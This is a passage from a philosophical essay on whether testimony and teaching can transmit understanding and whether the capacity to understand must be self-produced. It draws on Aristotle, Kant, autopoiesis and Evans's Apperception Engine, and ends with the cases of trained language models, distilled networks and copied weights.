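Paulina Sliwa argues for optimism more directly, by holding that understanding why something happened is the same as knowing why it happened. If testimony can transmit the knowledge, it can transmit the understanding. Pritchard's example was meant to show that the two differ, but Hazlett doubts that it does. The lodger could naturally say "I know it was the wiring, but I don't really know why the house burned down". She could also say that she understands why it burned down but doesn't get how the fire started. Hills thinks most people find it natural to say that someone knows why but doesn't understand why, and Hazlett says it would be interesting to test this.

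Even if Sliwa is right that understanding why is knowing why, that doesn't settle whether telling can pass on understanding. The investigator's first sentence told the lodger that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. If she still didn't know why it burned down, then the testimony didn't give her that knowledge, and the pessimist's comparison would reappear between two kinds of knowledge.

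Boyd's case for optimism doesn't depend on the identification. Some things are easy for nearly everyone to understand. Saying "move the paddle to hit the square" is enough to explain the early video game Pong. Other things are easy only for a particular person. An experienced boxer may understand how to fight a left-hander as soon as someone tells her that it is like fighting a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left hand. Boyd grants that testimony doesn't transmit the grasp of connections, but these hearers already have a network of connections, and the new information fits into it as they take it in.

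Grimm argues that such cases are common. He was waiting for an Underground train at Paddington when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it. Everyone on the platform then understood why there was no train. A critic might say that this is hardly any understanding, but Grimm replies that someone who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on flu. The passengers could now rule out a strike or a terrorist attack, just as the lodger can rule out lightning and arson after hearing the investigator's first sentence. In 2006, Grimm had used the driver who believed his mechanic about the ignition switch to argue that grasping takes more than accepting a claim, but he now counts even a slight grasp as understanding.

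A pessimist can object that in all these cases the hearer does the important part. Grimm compares this to giving someone a corkscrew in pieces, which hardly counts as giving them a corkscrew. But he thinks the hearer always has to contribute something when knowledge is passed on, too. If Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones, Robin learns nothing unless he knows some linguistics. Grimm concludes that testimony easily transmits knowledge, understanding and know-how, but only to hearers who are ready for them.

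This is a good reply to the view that knowledge passes from speaker to hearer like a parcel, but it doesn't remove the whole difference between knowledge and understanding. When the lodger heard the first sentence, she was ready to learn that faulty wiring caused the fire but not yet to understand how. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, states a plausible principle about knowledge. A hearer comes to know something if a speaker who knows it says so and the hearer believes it on that basis, with good reason to trust the speaker and no contrary evidence. No such principle holds for understanding, because all these conditions can be met while the hearer is still baffled.

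In her other paper, Malfatti explains why. To understand a fact, someone has to fit it in with their other beliefs. It may fail to fit because they couldn't have derived it from those beliefs, because it contradicts them, or because it has no proper connection with them. In her example, an angel tells Isaac Newton that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton trusts angels, so he believes this. But he lacks the mathematics to do anything with it, and it conflicts with much of his physics. To understand it, he would have to revise much of what he thinks about space and motion, and being told the fact isn't enough to bring about that revision.

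Pessimists are therefore right that the conditions for passing on knowledge are not enough for passing on understanding, but the stronger claim that nobody ever gains understanding by testimony is false. Boyd accepts that testimony may provide only the groundwork for understanding when something is difficult for the hearer.

### Lectures, and a teacher who doesn't understand

Most teaching takes much longer than a sentence, and Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, treats a series of history or biology lectures as extended testimony. He defines understanding as systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another, which broadens Aristotle's idea that understanding is knowledge of causes. A lecturer can transmit this knowledge piece by piece, so Greco sees no reason in principle why she couldn't transmit the whole system.

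Greco also explains why people think lectures can't transmit understanding. A research team needs some activities that bring in new information and others that distribute it to members who need it. Lectures mainly distribute knowledge, but the best teaching also shows pupils how to produce it themselves. He thinks people notice this and wrongly conclude that lectures can't transmit understanding.

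Whether this succeeds depends on his definition. A pupil could learn from a lecture that resistance produces heat and that heat ignites timber, remember both links, and still be unable to say what a fuse would have changed. Burnyeat would say that this pupil knows the connections only from the outside. Greco could reply that she doesn't yet know enough of them. But if understanding includes being able to answer new questions, as ability theorists hold, then any understanding requires some of what Greco assigns to the best teaching.

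Malfatti's main example in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* is a teacher who gives her pupils an understanding that she lacks herself. Lilith, a science teacher, has to give a seminar on climate change. She studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and learns to explain, apply and draw conclusions from the theory that human activity is warming the planet, but she privately thinks the theory is false and the warming is natural. Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the theory but not the warming itself. Her pupils assume that she means what she says, so they believe the theory as well as learning how it works, and they come to understand why the planet is warming.

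One objection is that Lilith merely relays what climate scientists already understand. Malfatti answers with a case in which Lilith's sister in India reports a plague of rats that no scientist has explained. Lilith works out that, if the theory is true, rising temperatures and water shortages could have killed off the cats that ate the rats. If she is right, her pupils are the first people to understand the plague.

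The example shows that a speaker can produce understanding that she lacks, but Lilith needs a good understanding of the theory to do it. When the hearer is an expert, the speaker may need much less. If the child in Pritchard's example tells an electrician that the socket was hot and buzzing the night before, the electrician may understand why the house burned down, while the child does not. Lilith passes on her understanding of the theory, but neither she nor the child can pass on an understanding of why the planet is warming or why the house burned down, because neither has one. What they say still causes their hearers to understand, which Zagzebski's remark about good teachers already allows for.

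### One explanation and the capacity to understand

When testimony fails to convey understanding, the failure is limited to a particular piece of understanding and a particular way of acquiring it. Before the investigator said more, the lodger lacked an explanation of one fire. A few more sentences were enough because she already had a general capacity to follow explanations. If they had not been enough, that would have shown that she needed a better explanation or more physics, but it would not have shown where that capacity came from.

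People can also produce abilities in others without testimony. Nobody can teach a newborn baby its first language by explaining the grammar, yet children learn to speak because of the people around them. Coaches regularly succeed in training swimmers, but not by talking alone. Hazlett mentions the film *The Matrix*, in which Neo learns kung fu when it is loaded into his brain. Neo is fictional, but anyone can copy the weights of the modulo-113 addition network to a second machine. Unless understanding depends on a system's history, the copy has as much grasp of addition as the original, even though nobody has explained anything to it.

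Plato's comparison with sight is about the capacity to learn, whereas Pritchard's example is about a single explanation. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the learner has to see for herself. But a surgeon can restore a patient's sight by removing a cataract, and the patient still does her own looking afterwards. Similarly, someone may have to grasp every connection for herself without having produced her own ability to do so.

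## Whether a capacity to understand must be self-produced

Many philosophers influenced by Aristotle or Kant think that nobody can simply hand over the capacity to understand, as they could a fact or a tool. They may be making any of three claims.

1. Origin: the capacity arose through the subject's own activity.
2. Upkeep: the subject's own activity keeps the capacity in being.
3. Ownership: when the subject exercises the capacity, the exercise is its own doing.

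None of these implies any of the others. A fire keeps itself going by heating fresh wood, even though someone else lit it. A woman on a borrowed bicycle pedals it herself, although she neither built it nor maintains it. If a drug could make a skill permanent, a self-taught pianist who took it would have produced her skill but would no longer need to maintain it.

### Aristotle on learning by doing

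In *De Anima* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes three ways of being a knower. A baby is a knower only in the sense that it belongs to a kind of animal that can learn. A woman who has learned grammar is a knower even while she sleeps, because she can use her knowledge whenever she wishes, if nothing prevents her. She exercises that knowledge when she recognises a letter as an A. Commentators call the baby's condition first potentiality and the sleeping grammarian's second potentiality.

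The distinction helps with a gap in Block's account of capacities, which didn't specify how much of a system's internal state we can change before we have given it a new capacity. Waking the grammarian only lets her use a capacity she already has, whereas the baby has to acquire one by learning, which Aristotle treats as a different kind of change from putting knowledge to use.

Aristotle says in *Metaphysics* Theta 5 that we have some capacities from birth, such as the senses, but must practise to acquire others. People learn the flute, for example, by playing it. This seems impossible, since a beginner can't play yet. Aristotle answers in Theta 8 that anything in the process of becoming something has already partly become it. A beginner who gets three notes right has a small part of the skill and uses it to acquire more.

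This is a modest origin claim, because Aristotle doesn't think the learner's activity is enough. In the same chapter he says that a musician comes from a musician, as a human being comes from a human being. He also makes an ownership claim. Fire can only heat things, but medical knowledge enables a doctor to cause either health or disease, so the doctor's desire or choice has to determine which.

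### Kant on what the mind produces

Kant's account of judgement concerns what makes a thought the thinker's own. He held that the senses supply the mind with material but never combine it. Someone can have ten dots in view without seeing that there are ten, because to see that, she has to run through them and hold them together. He called the mind's power to do this from its own resources spontaneity. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he argued that nobody can make a judgement while regarding it as the effect of some outside influence instead of her own reason. If you discovered that a hypnotist had planted your belief that 47 and 85 make 132, you would have to check the sum before you could treat it as your own conclusion.

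Kant also made a claim about origin when he described his theory as a kind of "epigenesis of pure reason" (*Critique of Pure Reason*, B167). Some biologists of his time believed in preformation, the view that an embryo was already complete in miniature before it began to grow. Supporters of epigenesis thought that its parts formed gradually through a productive power in living matter. Kant wanted to explain why our experience fits basic concepts such as cause. In his view, the mind produces these concepts, and experience is possible only because it does. He rejected both the idea that we extract them from experience and the idea that God implanted them in us ready-made and arranged for nature to agree with them. If God had implanted them, he objected, we could say only that we can't help thinking of events as having causes, not that events must have them.

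The objection to implanted concepts would also apply to concepts we got from evolution or an engineer. But producing a concept yourself doesn't guarantee that it fits the world either. Kant thought the mind's own concepts fit because the objects of experience are appearances, which those concepts help to shape. Someone who rejects that part of his philosophy has little reason to trust self-produced concepts more than implanted ones, particularly if whatever implanted them had first tested them against the world.

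In 1790, replying to his critic Johann August Eberhard, Kant wrote that none of our representations are innate and that we acquire even the most basic. He called this original acquisition, a term he took from law. People acquire something originally if it belonged to nobody before them, as when they settle unclaimed land. Similarly, nobody passes the concept of cause on to us. But Kant added that something innate in the subject must explain why these concepts arise and not others. So he thought that we produce our basic concepts through a capacity we don't produce ourselves.

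The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* reports that many readers find an early form of functionalism in Kant, because he treats the mind as a complex set of abilities. On that reading, a mind must be able to combine what its senses supply, and how it acquired that ability matters less.

### Reason as a way of having other powers

Matthew Boyle holds that rationality is the way in which a rational animal has all its powers, rather than one more power alongside perception and desire. McLear (2022) explains in *Rationality* that Boyle opposes "additive" theories, which first describe how an animal perceives and desires and then add a separate capacity to monitor the results. If Boyle is right, a woman and a crow who both see fruit on a tree don't see it in quite the same sense.

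Boyle's view would explain why nobody could make a crow rational by giving it a reasoning device and leaving its other powers unchanged. But it doesn't follow that a rational creature must produce its own rationality, since something outside the creature might transform all its powers at once. His view is mainly about what reason is like once a creature has it, so it is closer to the ownership claim than to the origin claim.

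McLear finds three commitments in the view that Boyle defends. The first is that reason isn't simply added to an independent stock of animal powers. The second is that a rational animal's other powers are themselves rational, or can't be identified without mentioning reason. The third is that reason affects when those powers operate and what they produce. McLear thinks that someone can accept the first and third but reject the second, which concerns the identity of the powers. A crystal glass in bubble wrap doesn't shatter when knocked, although it is as fragile as before. Reason might similarly change what we notice, by giving us control over our attention, without giving us a different kind of sight.

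McLear also doubts that Kant held the stronger view. According to students' notes of his lectures, Kant credited animals with intuitions, meaning direct representations of particular things, and the only thing he said they lack is concepts. Kant ranks kinds of cognition on a single scale, with animals at the lower levels. He often describes our animal nature as being in conflict with our reason, which would be strange if reason had already transformed it. McLear admits that the lecture notes are weaker evidence than Kant's own books, but the books also describe the conflict.

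John McDowell, another philosopher in this tradition, argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that babies begin life as mere animals and come to respond to reasons through their upbringing, which gives them what he calls a second nature. This comes close to denying the origin claim, since other people bring about the change. McDowell still accepts a form of ownership, because the child, once raised, responds to reasons herself.

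Sebastian Rödl is mostly concerned with ownership. On his account, when someone judges something for a good reason, her recognition of that reason explains her judgement, and she knows this in making it. Andrea Kern makes a similar claim about knowledge, but she also follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire rational capacities by exercising them before they have mastered them. In *Human Life, Rationality and Education* (2020), she holds that the idea of education is part of the idea of a human life. She rejects both the view that education produces what is distinctive about human beings and the view that a distinctive nature comes first and makes education possible. If she is right, a capacity can belong to a child by nature even though the child will never develop it without other people.

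### The regress argument

Psychologists and philosophers often explain human learning as animal learning plus something else, such as a grasp of general concepts, an ability to reflect on what one knows, or a special relationship with a teacher. In *Learning from another*, Moll and Kern (2020) object that these accounts can't explain where the extra capacity comes from. A child can't acquire it through human learning, because it is supposed to make human learning possible.

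One experiment shows how much a learner has to contribute. Four-year-olds had to get an object out of a narrow tube, which they could do by pouring in water so that the object floated up. Most failed, even after an adult told them about someone who had used water to solve a similar problem. But when the adult told them that water can be used as a tool, most of them thought of pouring it into the tube. That sentence doesn't mention tubes or floating, so the children had to see for themselves how it applied. The adult could have explained that too, but the children would still have had to see how the explanation applied.

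We can turn this into an argument about the capacity to understand.

1. A learner benefits from an instruction only if she sees how it applies to the case in front of her.
2. Seeing how an instruction applies is already an exercise of the capacity to understand.
3. So a learner who can benefit from instruction already has at least some of that capacity.
4. So instruction can't have given her all of it.

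The argument is valid, and its conclusion seems right. Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in 1895. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion, and asks Achilles to write down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts this premise too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to keep adding premises forever. Accepting more premises can't give the tortoise the ability to draw conclusions.

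Concluding that the learner produced the capacity herself is a much larger step, because the capacity could have come from at least four other sources.

The capacity might mature, as a child's second teeth do, if the brain develops in the usual way, or evolution might have supplied it. In 1975 Jerry Fodor used a regress of this kind to argue that nobody could learn a first language without already having an inner language to think in, and concluded that the inner language is innate. So the same kind of argument can lead to the view that we never acquire the capacity.

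Someone could also produce the capacity through training. Wittgenstein thought that a child's first lessons in language are more like training an animal than explaining something. The adult points, says a word and encourages the right response, and the child only needs to react in certain ways. The argument's first premise is about instructions, so it doesn't apply to such training. Finally, someone could copy the capacity from a system that already has it, for example by transferring a file of weights to another machine, which doesn't have to see how anything applies in order to receive them.

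Self-production also faces a regress. Suppose a child produced her capacity to understand by her own activity. If that activity was already an exercise of understanding, she had the capacity before she produced it. If it wasn't, then understanding can result from activity that involves none, and it is hard to see why that activity must always be hers and never a trainer's. Aristotle's answer about the flute makes the first option less absurd, because she might have started with a little understanding and used it to gain more. But that initial understanding still had to come from somewhere, and Moll and Kern don't say that the child made it. They treat learning as how immature members of a self-conscious form of life become mature ones, so we don't have to explain human learning by a prior capacity.

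### Living things that maintain themselves

Kant remarked in the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* that a tree is in a sense both cause and effect of itself, since it grows the leaves that feed it. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this idea more precise. They called living things autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components. These components interact to continually regenerate the network, and they also separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than the parts of the factory itself.

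Maturana and Varela held that living is a process of cognition. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson connects life and cognition through what matters to an organism. Sugar, for example, is food only because organisms such as bacteria need it to stay alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis (self-production) alone can't explain why things matter to an organism. A cell that merely holds together while conditions suit it doesn't treat some of those conditions as better than others. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, the organism's ability to register that it is heading towards breakdown and act to avoid it.

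These claims are about upkeep. They can't be about the origin of the whole organism, because every known cell comes from another cell. They offer an attractive account of how something could matter to a creature without first mattering to a designer or user. But their implications for understanding a subject such as arithmetic are less clear. A patient whose kidneys have failed relies on a machine and nurses for part of her upkeep, and this doesn't reduce her understanding of carrying in addition. Supporters can point out that the rest of her body still maintains itself, but they would then need to explain how that bears on her grasp of why ten units make one ten.

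Thompson could answer that nothing counts as right or wrong for a creature unless something matters to it. This is plausible if understanding includes caring whether an answer is correct, but less plausible as a condition on being able to work the answer out and explain it.

People also have to maintain many of their capacities in a more ordinary way, by exercising them. A girl who speaks Welsh until she is ten and then never uses it will forget most of it. But if a drug stopped her from forgetting, she could still speak Welsh at forty. Practice explains how people retain a capacity, but it doesn't seem to be part of having one.

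### A machine that makes its own rules

In *The Apperception Engine*, the computer scientist Richard Evans (2022) tries to build a machine that produces its own theory of whatever its sensors detect. He takes the design from Kant. He thinks that to make sense of a sequence of sensor readings, the machine has to do more than predict the next one. It has to reinterpret the readings as signs of an external world, made up of objects that last through time and change according to general laws.

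Suppose a sensor watches a lamp and reports *on, off, off, on, off, off*. No rule based only on the current reading can predict the next one, because *off* is sometimes followed by *off* and sometimes by *on*. But a theory in which the lamp cycles through three hidden states and shines in only one of them explains all six readings and predicts that the next will be *on*. Evans's program searches for theories of this kind and accepts only those that meet four conditions based on Kant's idea that experience must form a unity. Nobody labels the readings or tells the program which objects or laws to look for.

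*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that the program did much better than neural networks in a variety of domains, including some tasks it was not designed for. Switching off any of the four conditions made its performance noticeably worse. The neural networks dated from 2020 and were far weaker than current ones. The tests with the conditions switched off are more informative, because they suggest that the Kantian part of the design contributes to the program's performance.

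Evans also uses Kant's idea of an agent that gives itself laws as a specification for a machine that reprograms itself, and he thinks this could help explain how a machine's states might be about things in their own right. The program meets a version of the origin claim, since it produces the theory by its own search. But Evans wrote the search procedure and the four conditions, so the program didn't produce its own capacity to make theories. Kant could accept this, because he thought the ground of our own concepts is innate, which means we don't produce our capacity to understand either.

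Another objection starts from Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, which also draws on Kant. The paper describes a self-conscious subject as one who can take a stand on how things are, evaluate it by norms of truth and value, and revise it in light of reasons. Evans's program replaces a theory when its search finds a better one, but it can't ask whether its standard for "better" is the right one. People can ask this, though they rarely do, and most of us couldn't give a further reason for preferring a simple explanation to a complicated one. The objection is strongest against the idea that the program's theories are its own judgements, but it doesn't show that the program fails to make sense of the lamp.

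Some of the doubts are about Evans's reading of Kant. Compston (2024), in a review, takes Evans to claim that Kant's philosophy could supply the design for an artificial intelligence that is, in some essential respects, a person like us. That claim depends on Evans having read Kant correctly. Evans assumes that the object of an intuition exists only as part of the mind's own act, whereas other scholars think that intuitions relate us directly to material things. He prefers his reading partly because it gives the mind more to do, and says it is no coincidence that this reading can be turned into a program. These are sensible reasons for choosing a design, but they aren't evidence about what Kant thought.

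Kant's ethics is also a doubtful model for a mind that makes its own most basic rules. If no rule binds a lawgiver before she makes her first law, it is unclear what reason she could have to make it. In *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, Kleingeld (2023) repeats an argument she made with Marcus Willaschek that Kant never unequivocally claims that we give ourselves the moral law. If they are right, even Kant's self-governing agent may start from a law it didn't make.

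### The taught child and the trained network

Suppose a child understands why we carry in addition after her teacher explains it. If the origin claim means that her capacity came from her own activity alone, she doesn't meet it, and neither does anyone else, because evolution shaped people's brains and adults taught them to talk and count. If it means only that her activity contributed, she meets it easily, since she practised sums and thought about the explanation. She also meets the upkeep claim, because her body keeps itself alive and her homework keeps her in practice. When she works out a new sum and can say why each step is right, the work is her own in the sense the ownership claim requires.

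A language model trained on human text is harder to classify. Its own predictions during training help to shape its weights, but it doesn't choose its texts or seek corrections, whereas a child asks questions and returns to things that puzzled her. This difference is real but seems to be one of degree, since engineers can let a system choose some of its own examples, and a child has no control over how her brain cells change when she learns. The upkeep claim is easier to apply, and the model fails it because storage devices preserve its weights and people keep the machines running.

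One might try to decide whether a model's answers are its own by asking where they came from. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced what some small models write about themselves back to their training data. Chatbots' standard phrases denying consciousness were almost absent from the huge body of text the models first trained on, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers chose for later training. Leaving out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed the models' self-descriptions more than any rewording of the questions did. Šekrst concludes that neither a trained denial nor a trained claim of consciousness is evidence that it is true.

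Something a model learned in training may still be its own. One of Šekrst's conditions is that a report must depend on the state it describes, and the trained denials showed no such dependence. A model's answer to 36 plus 59 also results from training, but it changes when the numbers change. The test in both cases is what the answer depends on when the model gives it. The child's teacher also chose most of her examples, and we don't conclude that her sums are the teacher's. If origin settled the matter, then by Block's distinction between a machine's own intelligence and an echo of its programmers', no pupil would have intelligence of their own.

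*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* distinguishes knowing a subject from understanding it. On its account, a system knows a subject if one fixed mechanism gives right answers however far the subject extends, whether a programmer, training or evolution supplied that mechanism. Understanding concerns how a system constructs or modifies such mechanisms, a topic the paper leaves for later. The distinction is useful because a pupil who can devise a method for adding in base seven has an ability that a pupil with only the ordinary routine lacks. But a system could be able to construct new mechanisms even if somebody else had supplied every one it currently uses.

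### A smaller model and an exact copy

Engineers often train a small network on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean did this with networks that recognise handwritten digits. The large network's outputs included how much each picture resembled every other digit, so a certain 2 might look slightly like a 3 and hardly at all like a 4. In one test, they withheld every picture of a 3 from the small network. The small network learned that 3s never occur, but after the researchers corrected for this, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in a new set of pictures. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's outputs for pictures of other digits.

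The small network is like a pupil whose teacher was also taught. Training adjusted the small network's own weights, and it doesn't use the large network to classify a new digit, so neither the origin claim nor the ownership claim is a reason to treat the two networks differently. Their internal structures may still differ, because a small network can match a large one's answers without sharing its organisation, just as the networks that drew the same skull had very different internal structures. This difference could affect what the small network understands, but the reason would be its structure rather than its teacher.

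An exact copy of a model's weights is a better test of the origin claim, because the original and the copy are the same inside. Suppose an engineer trains a model on one machine and copies the weights to a second, identical machine. Both machines give the same answers, have the same functional organisation and contain the same internal models, if they contain any. Both also depend on other people for their upkeep, and whatever makes an answer the original's own doing is also present in the copy. But no learning took place on the second machine. If a capacity to understand has to arise through the subject's own activity, and the subject is the machine, then the original may understand while the copy can't.

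This is hard to accept, and it has an odd practical consequence. Companies usually train a model on one set of machines and run it on others, so almost every model people use is a copy.

A defender of the origin claim can reply that the subject is the model, not the machine, much as a novel is distinct from any printed book. All the copies then share a single history and meet the origin claim. Millikan's account of function supports this reply, since on her account functions can pass from one thing to another by copying. But the reply gives up much of what made the origin claim interesting, which was the idea that nobody can simply hand over the capacity. Anyone could do so in a few minutes by copying the model into a new machine. Only an accidental duplicate, such as Swampman or a file of random numbers that happened to match the model, would still lack the capacity.

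Some things depend on their past as well as their present state. A counterfeit note isn't real money even if it is identical to a real note, and you can't remember a wedding you didn't attend. Understanding may depend on its past in the same way, or it may be like being able to swim, which doesn't depend on how the ability was acquired.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives a reason to group understanding with swimming. It argues that we use the concept of understanding to pick out those who stay competent when conditions change. Someone who needs help with an unfamiliar sum therefore has no reason to prefer the original model to its copy. The paper also defines understanding as having an internal model that helps a system predict and compress what happens in some domain, and holds that people can pass understanding on through explanation. One could reject this definition and still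 accept the point about what the concept is for.

Origin matters for credit. If one pupil discovers why we carry when adding and another learns it from a teacher, the discoverer deserves more praise, even if both understand it equally well. Origin can also be good evidence of understanding, because a pupil who has worked something out probably understands it, while one who has heard an explanation may only have memorised the words. But this evidence matters less once we know how each pupil reaches her answers, and we already know that an exact copy has the same inner workings as the original.
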